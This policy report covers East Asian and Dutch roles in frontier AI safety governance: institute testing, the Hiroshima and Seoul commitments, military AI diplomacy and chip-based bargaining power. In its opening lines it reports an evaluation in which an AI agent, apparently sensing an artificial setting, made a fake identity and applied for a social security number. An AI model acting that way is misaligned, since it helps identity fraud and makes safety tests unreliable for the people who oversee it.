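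Some agents also seemed to realise that the situation was artificial. One created a fake identity and used it to apply for an American social security number, while describing the task as an exercise and advising responsible use. Such results are hard to interpret because the agent might have refused in real life or found another excuse to comply. Seah and colleagues recommend more realistic tools, which would give agents fewer clues.

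The cybersecurity tests came closer to the severe risks that frontier AI safety is about. The institutes gave two models hacking challenges and varied conditions such as the instructions, the tools and the amount of text each model could produce. Most changes made little difference. For example, doubling the text limit from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens gave almost no extra successes. But the models ran into faults in the test environment in 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed, so their scores may have been too low. Underestimating a dangerous ability is worse than overestimating it, because officials might conclude that a model is harmless when the test was broken.

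The models in the 2025 exercises were well behind today's frontier, so the scores are less valuable than what the testers learned. Seah and colleagues warn that more capable models may make better use of a larger allowance, so institutes cannot simply reuse the 2025 settings.

### Cooperation with the United States

In October 2025 the United States signed separate "Technology Prosperity Deals" with Japan and South Korea. These non-binding memoranda cover many technologies, including quantum computing and nuclear fusion. On AI safety, they call for CAISI and each country's institute to work more closely on measuring and setting standards for advanced models. They do not promise either institute access to unreleased American models.

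The clearest example of such cooperation came in January 2026, when 11 Americans spent four days at the South Korean institute discussing AI and weapons of mass destruction. They came from the State Department, CAISI, and the Lawrence Livermore and Pacific Northwest national laboratories, according to the Korea AI Safety Institute's *인공지능안전연구소와 미국 전문가, CBRN 분야 AI 안보 관련 논의 개최* (2026). Much of the discussion was about biology. The institute presented its "risk map", a method for identifying and organising new dangers.

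A civilian institute can hardly test for weapons knowledge without this kind of help, because it needs experts who know which answers would help an attacker, and much of that knowledge is secret. The meeting followed up a workshop held at Livermore in August 2025, two months before the October deal, so the deal was probably not its main cause. Contacts between specialists have been at least as important as the formal agreement.

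### What the Asian institutes add

American and British testers already examine the leading models for the worst dangers, with better access and more staff than their Korean and Japanese counterparts. A Korean or Japanese institute would add little by repeating those tests on the same model a month after release. It can contribute more in areas where it has knowledge the American and British testers lack.

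Someone who wants help with a weapon can ask in Korean as easily as in English, so a safeguard that works only in English leaves English speakers at risk too. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), from an association of leading developers, accepts that models have cultural blind spots but says much remains unknown about how these affect weapons and cyber risks. It cites a Singaporean exercise in which more than 350 people from nine Asian countries got models to produce over 1,000 stereotypes. This is good evidence of blind spots, but stereotypes are not severe harms of the kind weapons or cyberattacks cause. Neither of the 2025 language exercises tested for weapons knowledge, and native-speaking testers could now be most useful there.

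These institutes can also repeat each other's work, as the Korean and Singaporean results show. The Japanese and South Korean institutes have started to work together more, and held their first joint technical workshop in October 2026, with about 30 people over two days, according to 日本時事新聞. Institutes can also test domestic models that foreign institutes have little reason to examine. South Korea's institute has the best opportunity to do this because its parent ministry also runs the national model contest.

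None of the Asian institutes is publicly known to have delayed, stopped or changed a frontier model's release. Even the British and American institutes have mainly led developers to fix flaws. In September 2025 OpenAI said it had fixed two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent within one business day of a report from CAISI, and had strengthened its safeguards against biological misuse after British testers found weaknesses. ChatGPT Agent was already on sale when CAISI found the flaws, and OpenAI did not withdraw it. An institute in Seoul or Tokyo could get similar fixes without new legal powers by finding a serious flaw in a public model and reporting it to a developer willing to fix it.

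## International commitments that these countries helped to write

Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands have each led or co-led an international effort on AI since 2023. Japan started the Hiroshima AI Process as chair of the G7, a group of seven large democracies. South Korea and the United Kingdom hosted the 2024 summit where leading developers promised to publish safety frameworks. The Netherlands and South Korea organized a series of summits on military AI and took the subject to the United Nations. Companies and governments are not legally bound to follow any of the resulting texts.

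### The Hiroshima AI Process

Japan launched the Hiroshima AI Process at the G7 summit in May 2023, when governments were trying to respond to the rapid spread of generative AI. By December, ministers had adopted a set of principles for everyone who works with advanced AI and a more detailed code of conduct for the companies that develop it. The code calls for developers to take 11 actions, according to *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). These include finding and reducing risks, reporting publicly on their systems, helping people recognise AI-generated content, and working on technical standards.

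The code had no way to check whether anyone followed it. Italy took up that problem when it chaired the G7 in 2024, and the members asked the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, to work out how to monitor the code, according to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024). The OECD tested a reporting form that summer and launched it in February 2025. Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code* (2025) lists 13 companies that had committed to use it, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft.

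The form has 39 questions on topics such as how a company assesses risks, protects its systems and handles incidents. For instance, a developer might explain who in the company decides whether a model is safe to release. The OECD publishes the answers in full but does not check them, and the framework has no penalty for misleading answers.

By late November 2026 the OECD had published 60 reports, 25 in 2025 and 35 in October and November 2026. Several companies have reported twice, so fewer than 60 organisations have filed. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft filed in both years, while Meta and xAI filed in neither. No Dutch or Taiwanese organisation has filed. Samsung, Naver and LG have not filed either, and South Korea's three reports came from a small firm, By My Side Labs, and from Fayston Preparatory School, which filed twice.

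The reports contain more information about how companies organise their safety work than about how safe their models are. Bogen and colleagues reviewed the first 24, which ranged from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen described practices across the whole company, ten combined this with information on particular models, and only one focused on models. Several organisations marked some questions "not applicable". A reader could learn that two developers test for dangerous abilities, but would struggle to tell which tests more thoroughly. Researchers at the University of Tokyo suggested scoring or ranking the reports, which would have made comparison easier, but met objections in their interviews and consultation with participants.

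Filling in the form does seem to benefit companies. Bogen and colleagues found that it can lead a company with immature procedures to improve them, and can get the departments of a large developer to coordinate. The *Reporting Framework* by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications also lists internal benefits that participants reported. However, this evidence comes mostly from organisations that chose to take part, and the ministry has an interest in the framework's success.

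The OECD released a second version of the form in May 2026. It has separate questions for companies that develop models, those that build applications and those that use other companies' systems, and it covers AI agents. The OECD (2026) said more than 50 organisations had pledged to use it. By late November, Amazon, Mistral AI, SoftBank and Preferred Networks had pledged but had no new report on the list.

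The separate questions should make frontier developers easier to compare. But the new version also aims to attract small firms, and most of the organisations that joined in 2026 do not train frontier models. The growing number of reports therefore adds less to public knowledge of frontier AI safety than it might seem to.

The host country affects who takes part. Japanese organisations filed nine of the 25 reports in 2025, more than any other country's. French organisations filed none that year and ten in 2026, when France chaired the G7 and hosted the launch of the new form. Governments evidently can persuade companies at home to file reports, though South Korea has not persuaded its largest companies to do so.

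Japan deserves much of the credit for the process. It chose the subject, and it was still co-hosting events to promote the framework in New Delhi in February 2026, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework*. The group of supporters has grown to 57 countries and one region. But Japan needed the agreement of the other G7 members, including the United States. The reports matter for frontier safety only because a few American developers decided to write them. Japan's place in the chip supply chain seems to have played no part. Its influence came from chairing the G7, a role that rotates every year, and Italy, which has no comparable position in AI chips, used the same role to get the monitoring started.

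### The Seoul commitments

The Seoul summit of May 21 and 22, 2024, was the second in a series that the British government began at Bletchley Park in November 2023. On the first day, 16 companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* called the agreement "a world first" because the companies came from the United States, China, the Middle East and Europe, but this description left out Naver and Samsung, which are from South Korea, the summit's co-host. More companies had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

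Each company promised to publish a framework explaining how it would measure the severe risks of its models, at what point a risk would become intolerable, and how it would stay below that threshold. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if its safeguards could not keep the risk below the threshold. According to the law firm Freshfields, the companies had to publish these details before the next summit, which France hosted in February 2025.

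The text lets each company choose its own threshold. One company might set it at serious help that would let a person with no scientific training make a biological weapon, while another might set it only at help with weapons nobody has made before. Both would comply. Governments at Seoul hoped to work on common thresholds in time for the French summit, but that summit ended without any.

No organisation is formally responsible for checking the promises, but the nonprofit METR keeps a list of published frameworks. By December 2025 it included at least eleven companies, ten of them among the original 16, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Naver is on the list, but Samsung is not.

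Anthropic and OpenAI had published such policies in 2023, and Google DeepMind published its own days before the Seoul summit, so the Seoul text mainly spread a practice that leading developers had already begun. The deadline did have some effect. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Cohere and G42 published their policies in February 2025, just before the French summit or as it opened. xAI published only a draft and promised a final version within three months, but did not publish it until August. That same month, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the commitments by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before it published detailed safety information. Google said it had honoured them, and nobody had the authority to settle the dispute.

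Some companies later loosened their frameworks. In April 2025 OpenAI said it might relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise not to train more capable models unless it could ensure beforehand that its safeguards were adequate. Anthropic's change is more serious under the Seoul text, because the text covers developing a dangerous model as well as releasing it. But a company can rewrite its own framework and remain a signatory.

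The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio warned at the time that the voluntary pledge would need regulation alongside it, Tech Monitor reported. Some regulation has followed. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, and companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice must write one and share it with the AI Office. South Korea's AI Basic Act requires developers to report their safety results to the science ministry but not to publish anything. The law therefore requires less public disclosure than companies promised at the summit South Korea hosted.

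The British government contributed more than the South Korean one. It started the summit series and published the commitments on its website, where it also keeps the list of signatories. TechRepublic's *AI Seoul Summit* quotes the British technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, calling the agreements the beginning of "Phase Two of our AI Safety agenda". South Korea hosted the summit and probably helped to bring in Samsung and Naver. The companies mattered most, because the commitments covered policies that three of them already had, and the companies have since decided how much to keep.

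Nothing suggests that South Korea used its memory chips as leverage to get the signatures. Samsung signed as an AI developer, and the commitments do not mention hardware. By contrast, Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposed an agreement under which only countries with certified rules for frontier AI could import advanced chips. No government proposed anything similar in Seoul.

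### Military AI and the United Nations

Rules on military AI overlap only partly with frontier AI safety. They cover software that selects targets or sorts intelligence, which does not have to run on a frontier model, and they are meant for armed forces rather than developers. But they deal with the same danger of people losing control of a system, and they cover military uses, which the EU AI Act excludes.

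In 2023 the Dutch government created a series of summits called Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). Until then, diplomats had mainly discussed autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention. The Netherlands wanted a wider discussion that included companies and researchers, according to Just Security's *AI in the Military Domain* (2026). South Korea became co-chair and hosted the second summit. The organisers did not invite Russia, because of its invasion of Ukraine.

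| Summit | Final text | States that endorsed it | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | Call to Action | More than 50 | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| Seoul, September 2024 | Blueprint for Action | More than 60 | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| A Coruña, Spain, February 2026 | Pathways to Action | 45 | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |

The figures for the first two summits come from *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary from RSIS, a research school in Singapore. *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), from Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands among the states that endorsed the third summit's text. Eighty-five states attended that summit, so almost half had still not endorsed the text months later.

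The 2026 text has 20 points. It calls for human oversight of weapons that use AI, clear chains of command, risk assessments and training for personnel, according to Capacity's *US and China snub military AI agreement at global summit* (2026). It does not require inspections or reporting, so outsiders have little way to tell whether an army that endorsed it has changed anything. A commission set up by the Dutch foreign ministry recommended a binding agreement to keep humans in charge of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The text leaves this out, along with the commission's proposals for a permanent dialogue and a network of experts. RSIS thinks nuclear-armed states would not have accepted limits on how they use their arsenals.

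Delegates at the third summit told Reuters that uncertainty about relations between Washington and its allies had also made some countries hesitate to sign joint agreements, as Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026) reported. Kenya has since offered to host a fourth summit in April 2027, so the series will continue for now without the endorsement of either leading AI power.

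#### The Dutch and Korean resolutions

The Netherlands and South Korea have also sponsored a resolution on military AI at the UN General Assembly every year since 2024. The first asked states to consider uses of AI beyond weapon systems, according to *Artificial intelligence in the military domain*, from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR. The second set up three days of informal talks in Geneva in June 2026. The United States and Russia voted against the second resolution, and China voted in favour. Russia attended the talks anyway, but the United States did not, having argued that deciding the future of AI at the UN would violate national sovereignty.

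On October 30, 2026, the Assembly's disarmament committee adopted the third resolution with the support of 171 states. It provides for a "structured dialogue" on the responsible military use of AI, according to *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year* (2026), an article on the South Korean government's website. The sponsors have moved the subject from a summit where the host chooses who attends to a forum open to every UN member. So far they have secured more talks, but no state has to change its weapons or procedures.

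The two sponsors could do this without American support because the General Assembly decides by vote, but a majority vote cannot make the strongest military powers accept limits. The sponsors also put in steady work. South Korea, for example, joined Spain in paying for the institute's study of regional consultations on military AI (Afina, 2026, *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance*).

The change of US administration in January 2025 explains the record on military AI much better than chip power, which again does not fit. Memory became the main bottleneck in AI chip production during 2025, so the United States was becoming more dependent on South Korea when it stopped endorsing the REAIM texts.

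#### The November decision on autonomous weapons

Negotiations on autonomous weapons take place separately, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, where any of the 128 parties can block a decision. A group of experts had worked on the subject since 2016. In September 2026, under a Dutch chair, all 128 parties accepted a non-binding document as a possible basis for future rules, according to The Hague Insider's *Consensus in Geneva* (2026).

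In November the parties had to decide what to do with it. Most wanted to negotiate a binding treaty, but the United States and Russia were reluctant, according to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). After an all-night session, the conference agreed on November 21 that experts should draft an international instrument by consensus. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) says the agreement leaves open whether the instrument will be binding. The experts have two years to finish, according to The Science Diplomat's "U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty" (November 2026).

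The REAIM summits helped keep military AI on diplomats' agendas, but they did not produce this decision. The Netherlands contributed more directly by chairing the September talks. None of the four chip-producing countries was among the seven states that led the push for a treaty within a year, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report. A chair has to find wording that everyone can accept, which in practice gives the most weight to the states that want the least. The two-year process will also run by consensus, so the United States or Russia could still block a binding result.

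### Taiwan's exclusion and its other routes

Taiwan has been outside the UN since 1971, when the General Assembly gave China's seat to the government in Beijing. It therefore cannot vote on the Dutch and Korean resolutions or join the weapons convention. It does not belong to the G7, the OECD or the international network of safety institutes, and it is not among the states that endorsed the 2026 REAIM text.

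The exclusion also affects companies. The Hiroshima reporting framework was originally open to organisations from countries that belonged to the OECD or a related AI partnership, or that adhered to the OECD's recommendation on AI. Taiwan meets none of these conditions, so a developer such as MediaTek could probably report only through a subsidiary abroad. The Seoul commitments had no such rule, but none of the 16 original signatories was Taiwanese. TSMC would have had little reason to sign, because it makes chips and does not train frontier models.

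Taiwan thus has the least formal say in writing international commitments, although it is the strongest of the four in chip manufacturing. The cause is its diplomatic status and pressure from Beijing, so its case is poor evidence about whether chip power generally brings influence over such commitments. Still, buyers' dependence on TSMC has not been enough to overcome either obstacle.

Taiwan can take part in bodies whose members are economies that need not be states. The most important is APEC, the forum for Pacific economies, where it is called "Chinese Taipei". When South Korea hosted APEC in 2025, the leaders adopted an AI initiative that the United States, China and Taiwan all supported. This gave Taiwan a place in an AI agreement, but hardly any say over frontier safety, because the initiative is mainly about growth, skills and infrastructure. Taiwanese officials also took part in the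 launch of Pax Silica, a US-led initiative on AI supply chains. Elsewhere, Taiwan relies on semi-official offices that handle its relations with countries such as Japan and South Korea, and on contacts between companies, universities and research centres.

### A proposal for Japan, South Korea and Taiwan

The opinion article in Taiwan News that described the three countries' competition over light rules also suggests a way out of it. If each government knew that its neighbours expected similar safeguards, it would have less reason to fear losing business by adopting them. The article proposes to build up cooperation in three stages:

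- Officials would hold an annual working-level dialogue, rotating among Taipei, Tokyo and Seoul, through the semi-official channels that already exist.
- Technical groups would then work on a few shared products, such as standards for advanced models and a system for reporting serious AI incidents across borders.
- Projects between pairs of countries would prepare for wider coordination. Japan and Taiwan could work together on evaluating models, for instance, while South Korea and Taiwan could begin with meetings of outside experts, with or without officials present.

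The caution comes from experience with "Chip 4", a group that the United States proposed in 2022 for itself, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan to make chip supplies more secure. It achieved little because of political tensions among the members and Chinese pressure. A formal body on AI could meet the same resistance from Beijing, which is why the article recommends keeping the talks at working level.

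The incident system would be the most useful part for frontier safety and the hardest to start. Taiwan's law does not require developers to report incidents, Japan's planned reporting duty cannot take effect before 2027, and South Korea's ministry would have to decide how much confidential information it could share. Shared tests would be easier to start because the three could begin with models that are already public.

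The plan could also attract developers such as Anthropic, which has already asked for countries to accept one another's evaluations and reports. The article presents the three countries' strength in chips, chipmaking equipment and memory as a reason to cooperate, but does not suggest withholding these products from developers that refuse to take part.

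## Whether a supply-chain position gives bargaining power

A country that makes something others need can threaten to stop supplying it unless they meet a demand. Governments have tried this with chips and chipmaking materials several times since 2019, with mixed results. The outcomes depended on how much it hurt the other side to go without the product, whether the supplier could bear to lose the sale, and how the other side could retaliate.

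### Weaponized interdependence

The idea that a supply-chain position gives bargaining power comes mainly from two political scientists, Farrell and Newman. Their *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019) describes the world economy as a network of banks, factories and internet exchanges. Newcomers to a growing network tend to connect to the members that already have the most connections, so a few hubs end up handling much of the traffic. Businesses build hubs to save money, but a government with authority over one can use it against other countries. Farrell and Newman therefore argued against the view that global trade spreads power around by making countries depend on each other.

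"Weaponized Interdependence" describes two ways a government can use its authority over a network's hub. Through the "panopticon effect", it collects information that passes through the hub, and through the "chokepoint effect", it shuts others out. The paper tested the theory on the internet and on SWIFT, the messaging system that banks use to arrange international transfers. The United States and its allies could use both effects in finance. On the internet, the United States could collect information but lacked the domestic institutions to order other countries cut off. Authority over a hub is therefore of limited use to a government that has no law allowing it to use the hub in these ways.

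*The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (Drezner, 2020) defines weaponized interdependence as exploiting a position in a network to gain a bargaining advantage. Causing harm does not meet this definition unless the other side changes a decision.

Chip supply chains fit the theory, but two governments can have authority over the same hub, which complicates it. SWIFT is a Belgian company, but in 2018 it cut off Iranian banks under American pressure, even though the EU wanted to keep them connected. ASML is in a similar position because the Dutch and American governments can both control its exports. Farrell and Newman have since argued in *The Weaponized World Economy*, published in Foreign Affairs, that the United States now has to defend itself against chokepoints held by others. Their argument applies better to chokepoints held by China than to those held by an American ally.

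### Six conditions for bargaining power

Farrell and Newman's theory requires authority over a hub and suitable laws. Dylan, who led policy work at the UK AI Security Institute and publishes under a first name only, gives three conditions for middle powers in *Challenges to Chokepoints*. The other side must be unable to replace the product easily, must lose more than the middle power does, and must not be able to win by escalating. A threat also needs a demand that the other side can be seen to meet. Together these give six conditions:

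1. The country controls a good that the other side needs, even if several companies make it.
2. It has the legal power to withhold the good for the purpose it has in mind. A law that allows controls for public security may not allow them for a trade dispute.
3. It can bear the cost of lost sales, including the damage to its suppliers and its reputation for reliability.
4. The other side cannot soon find or build a substitute.
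5. Both sides can check whether the demand has been met. "Withdraw this order" is easy to check, while "develop AI responsibly" is not.
6. The country can survive retaliation, which may come in an unrelated area such as tariffs, finance or military protection.

How quickly an embargo hurts a buyer depends on the product. An assembly line for AI accelerators stops when its stock of memory runs out, so a South Korean embargo could have an effect within weeks. A Dutch embargo on EUV machines would mainly prevent chipmakers from expanding production, unless it also covered servicing of the machines they already have. The Netherlands would start losing revenue with the first cancelled delivery, and might do so for a long time before the buyer was under much pressure.

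### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. A supplier country refuses to sell a component to a buyer country until the buyer adopts a certain rule. The supplier loses €1 billion a month in sales and another €0.5 billion to the buyer's retaliation. The buyer loses €4 billion a month without the component. Adopting the rule would cost the buyer €30 billion, and the supplier is willing to lose up to €15 billion in total.

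Suppose the buyer gives in once its losses equal the cost of adopting the rule:

€30 billion ÷ €4 billion a month = 7.5 months

After 7.5 months the supplier has lost 7.5 × €1.5 billion = €11.25 billion, which is below its limit, so it wins. If retaliation costs it €1.5 billion a month instead, it loses €2.5 billion a month in total, reaches its limit after six months and gives up.

| | Original figures | Heavier retaliation | Substitute after six months |
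|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier's monthly loss | €1.5 billion | €2.5 billion | €1.5 billion |
| Supplier reaches its limit after | 10 months | 6 months | 10 months |
| Buyer's losses reach €30 billion after | 7.5 months | 7.5 months | Never, since they stop at €24 billion |
| Who gives way? | The buyer | The supplier | The buyer never does |

The buyer loses far more per month than the supplier in all three versions, but gives way in only one. To last 7.5 months, the supplier can lose at most €2 billion a month, so retaliation that costs it more than another €1 billion a month will make it give way first. Because the buyer chooses how hard to retaliate, a large country with many ways to do so can often decide the outcome, although retaliating may harm it too.

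A far-sighted buyer would decide before its losses built up. It would adopt the rule at once if it knew that the supplier could last ten months, because it would expect to lose €40 billion by holding out, but it would hold out if it knew that the supplier could last only six months, when the expected loss would be €24 billion. So a believable threat can work without anyone stopping a shipment. In practice, neither side knows the other's limit, and both have reason to exaggerate their own.

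The size of the demand matters as much as the damage. If the rule cost the buyer only €8 billion, the buyer would give in after two months, by which time the supplier would have lost €3 billion. A country that cannot bear losses for long should therefore do better with a modest demand, unless the buyer fears that giving in once will invite more.

### Four cases

Of the four cases here, only China clearly got much of what it wanted, and it was not one of the chip-producing middle powers.

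| | Japan and South Korea, 2019 | Netherlands and United States, 2022–2024 | China and the Netherlands, 2025 | Taiwan and South Africa, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source of pressure | Licences for three chemicals | ASML's lithography machines, without an open threat | A ban on exporting Nexperia's chips | Licences for 47 chip products |
| What the supplier wanted | No official demand | Milder and later controls | An end to Dutch intervention in the company | Better treatment of its liaison office |
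| Could the other side find a substitute soon? | Yes, for the chemical most affected | No | No | Probably, for many products |
| Result | South Korea found other suppliers | The Dutch adopted controls, after some delay | The Dutch suspended their order | Taiwan suspended the restrictions in return for talks |

#### Japan and South Korea, 2019

In late 2018 South Korea's Supreme Court ordered Japanese companies to compensate Koreans they had forced to work in the 1940s. Japan disputed the ruling, and Kim (2024) treats Japan's export controls of July 2019 as a response to it. The controls covered photoresist, hydrogen fluoride (used by chipmakers for etching and cleaning) and fluorinated polyimide (used in displays). Japanese companies had been able to send these materials to South Korea under bulk licences. From July 4 they needed individual licences and had to apply to the trade ministry's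 head office, according to Baker McKenzie (2019).

The ministry said that relations of trust with South Korea had been "significantly harmed", according to the news agency BSS. It made no official demand, so Seoul had no clear way to end the restrictions by complying. *Disrupting Supply Chains*, from KEI, a Washington institute on the Korean economy, stresses that Japan never imposed a ban. The pressure came from slower paperwork and the suggestion that a ban could follow. Korean survey data showed that businesses were very worried about uncertainty over even small amounts of highly specialised trade.

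South Korea's monthly imports of Japanese hydrogen fluoride fell by 87% in a year, from $5.29 million to $680,000, according to Asia Business Daily's *No Major Damage Reported... Ultimately, Both Countries Lose the Game*. Korean companies such as Soulbrain replaced some of the supply. *The Impact of Export Controls on International Trade* (Makioka and Zhang, 2024) found that South Korea also turned to other countries, including Belgium, the United States and Taiwan. Production rose at Korean firms and at Japanese companies' plants in South Korea. Seoul also retaliated by tightening its own export controls on Japan in September 2019, and the two governments began talks under World Trade Organization rules, according to statements by METI, Japan's trade ministry.

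Liu (2026), in *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*, cites the episode as an example of pressure leading the other side to develop its own industry. That is right for hydrogen fluoride, but Makioka and Zhang found no comparable fall in exports of photoresist, where Japan's position is much stronger. Japan kept approving photoresist sales, so the case shows how South Korea coped without a chemical it could replace. It offers little evidence of how long Samsung could have run its most advanced lines without Japanese photoresist.

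Japan lifted the restrictions in March 2023, after a new South Korean government proposed compensating the victims through a Korean foundation. Japanese officials could count that as a success, but it came more than three and a half years after the restrictions began. By then South Korea had a president who wanted better relations with Tokyo, and its chipmakers had long since adapted.

#### The Netherlands and the United States, 2022–2024

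In November 2022, Dutch trade minister Liesje Schreinemacher said that Washington could not simply impose export controls on her country, "because the Americans need us too." Dylan interviewed senior former American and Dutch officials to find out whether that need gave the Dutch any influence.

Some of the evidence supports her. The United States put export controls on its own toolmakers in October 2022, before the Dutch acted. Alan Estevez, the official in charge of the controls, called this a "down payment" to show allies that American companies would bear some of the cost. The two governments reached an unpublished agreement in January 2023, but the Dutch controls did not take effect until that September. The Dutch government then issued licences that let ASML continue some shipments until January 2024. China's share of ASML's sales rose from 14% in 2022 to 29% in 2023.

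The interviews suggest a less flattering explanation. The governments had agreed the timetable in advance, and the Dutch government revoked some of the licences after the US government discovered them. The United States could have used the foreign direct product rule from the start, and one official called it a "pistol on the table". Interviewees who explained why it waited mostly cited President Biden's commitment to alliances, along with some fear that foreign companies would stop using American parts. None of the former American officials mentioned fear of Dutch retaliation, and several wished they had moved faster.

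Former officials may prefer to remember their restraint as a choice. The fear that companies would stop using American parts also gives suppliers influence, though it takes years to have an effect. The Dutch government never threatened to withhold machines from American customers, so the interviews cannot show how Washington would have reacted if it had.

Dylan thinks such a threat would not have been credible. ASML depends on American light sources, and it makes its EUV machines under a licence from the US Department of Energy. If the Dutch government stopped deliveries of the machines, American officials could stop the supply of parts. The United States would lose machines, and the Netherlands would lose its most valuable company's business. The case is good evidence that Dutch control of ASML did not deter Washington. That control did gain the Dutch time, which was worth a lot of money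 to ASML, but much of that time was due to an American president's views on alliances, which a later president might not share.

#### China and the Netherlands, 2025

Nexperia, a Chinese-owned company based in Nijmegen, the Netherlands, makes cheap, simple chips such as diodes and transistors. On September 30, 2025, the Dutch government used a 1952 law on the supply of essential goods to take power over the company's major decisions, because it feared that management was moving technology and production capacity to China. On October 4, China responded by barring exports from Nexperia's Chinese operations, which packaged about 70% of the company's products. Carmakers around the world ran short of chips within weeks (Gore-Langton, 2026, *Netherlands joins US chip pact while fighting ASML export curbs*).

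In the Nexperia dispute, China met nearly all the conditions for bargaining power, even though diodes are not a frontier technology. It had the legal power to stop the exports, and the cost was tiny for an economy of its size. Carmakers could not switch quickly because they have to test and approve a new part before using it. China could easily tell whether its demand had been met, since the Dutch order was either in force or not. The Netherlands had few ways to retaliate. Nexperia's Dutch management stopped sending silicon wafers to the Chinese factory, but this threatened to prolong the shortage for European carmakers too.

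The Dutch minister suspended the order on November 19, about six weeks after the export ban. By then, China had begun to allow some shipments after Donald Trump and Xi Jinping reached a truce in late October, so Chinese pressure on The Hague was not the only reason the crisis eased. China also did not get everything it wanted, because a Dutch court's separate suspension of Nexperia's Chinese chief executive stayed in force.

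#### Taiwan and South Africa, 2025

South Africa does not formally recognise Taiwan. Under its policy towards Beijing, it told Taiwan to move its liaison office out of Pretoria, the seat of government, and in 2025 it reclassified the office as a trade office. On September 23, 2025, Taiwan announced that exporters would need permission to send 47 chip products to South Africa, starting in about two months. On September 25, it suspended the plan because South Africa had asked for talks.

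South Africa responded unusually fast, but it had not reversed its treatment of the office when Taiwan backed off. The restrictions never took effect, so nobody knows how much they would have hurt South Africa. Its companies could probably have bought many of the chips from distributors elsewhere. South African officials also pointed out that their country supplies palladium, a metal that chipmakers need. Even a small customer may therefore have something to withhold, though Taiwan could probably have found palladium elsewhere.

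### Pressure on Washington

The four countries have mostly used chips to put pressure on China or on countries with little power over them. The United States supported the Dutch and Japanese controls on sales to China, and in return exempted both countries from some of its own rules. Japan put pressure on a neighbour in 2019, and Taiwan did the same to a distant trading partner in 2025.

Safety conditions would also have to reach American developers, which train most of the leading models. South Korea and Taiwan would do well on need and substitution. The four countries would do badly on legal power and retaliation:

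- Their export laws mostly deal with weapons and public security. A minister would need to show that these laws allow a refusal to sell to an American company over how it tests its models.
- American jurisdiction reaches into their factories.
- Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands rely on military alliances with the United States, and Taiwan relies on American weapons. Dylan's interviews already treated escalation into security or finance as a reason for Dutch caution over ASML.
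- The United States can cut off frontier models, as it did for 18 days in June 2026.

An embargo would often hurt other companies before it hurt the AI developers it was meant to influence. A Dutch embargo would hit ASML's customers, including TSMC, Samsung and SK hynix, before it affected OpenAI or Anthropic. A South Korean embargo would affect the developers sooner, through Nvidia and the other chip designers, but those designers have no control over how a developer tests its models.

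Many safety measures cost little, which makes it easier for a chip-producing country to get developers to adopt them. A large developer would lose much less by paying for an outside evaluation than by going months without new chips. But the American government would be letting a foreign supplier set conditions for its most important companies, and it might resist even a modest demand to avoid setting that precedent.

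Siyi Liu, the Cambridge researcher who cited the Japanese case, proposes that such countries form coalitions to gain bargaining power, combining their different strengths and negotiating together. A joint refusal would be harder to get around than a refusal by the Netherlands alone. But every member would have to accept losses at the same time, and the United States could offer any of them a separate deal. The United States also leads the existing coalition for AI supply chains.

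### Pax Silica

The US State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure the AI supply chain, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. According to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026), the original signatories were the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. By August 2026 there were 25 signatories, and 35 countries had signed a separate statement on AI. In June, The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) listed Germany as a member.

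The declaration is short and sets no binding duties. Its signatories say they want to cooperate on supply chains and investment security, protect sensitive technology, and respond to unfair trade practices such as dumping. The December text, reproduced in NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential*, mentions "coercive dependencies" and networks free from the control of "countries or entities of concern". A later *Pax Silica Declaration*, published by the Lithuanian government, softens the first phrase to "excessive dependencies" and omits the countries of concern and a reference to President Trump. These changes made the text easier to sign for governments that trade heavily with China.

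The Netherlands attended the launch but did not sign until June 23, 2026. Sjoerdsma, the trade minister, told a Dutch newspaper that it was crucial to join in coordination with European partners, as Gore-Langton reported. The EU joined the same week, according to the European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026). The Government of the Netherlands' *The Netherlands joins Pax Silica alliance* (2026) gives economic reasons for joining, namely more resilient supply chains, more financing for AI, and high-tech jobs.

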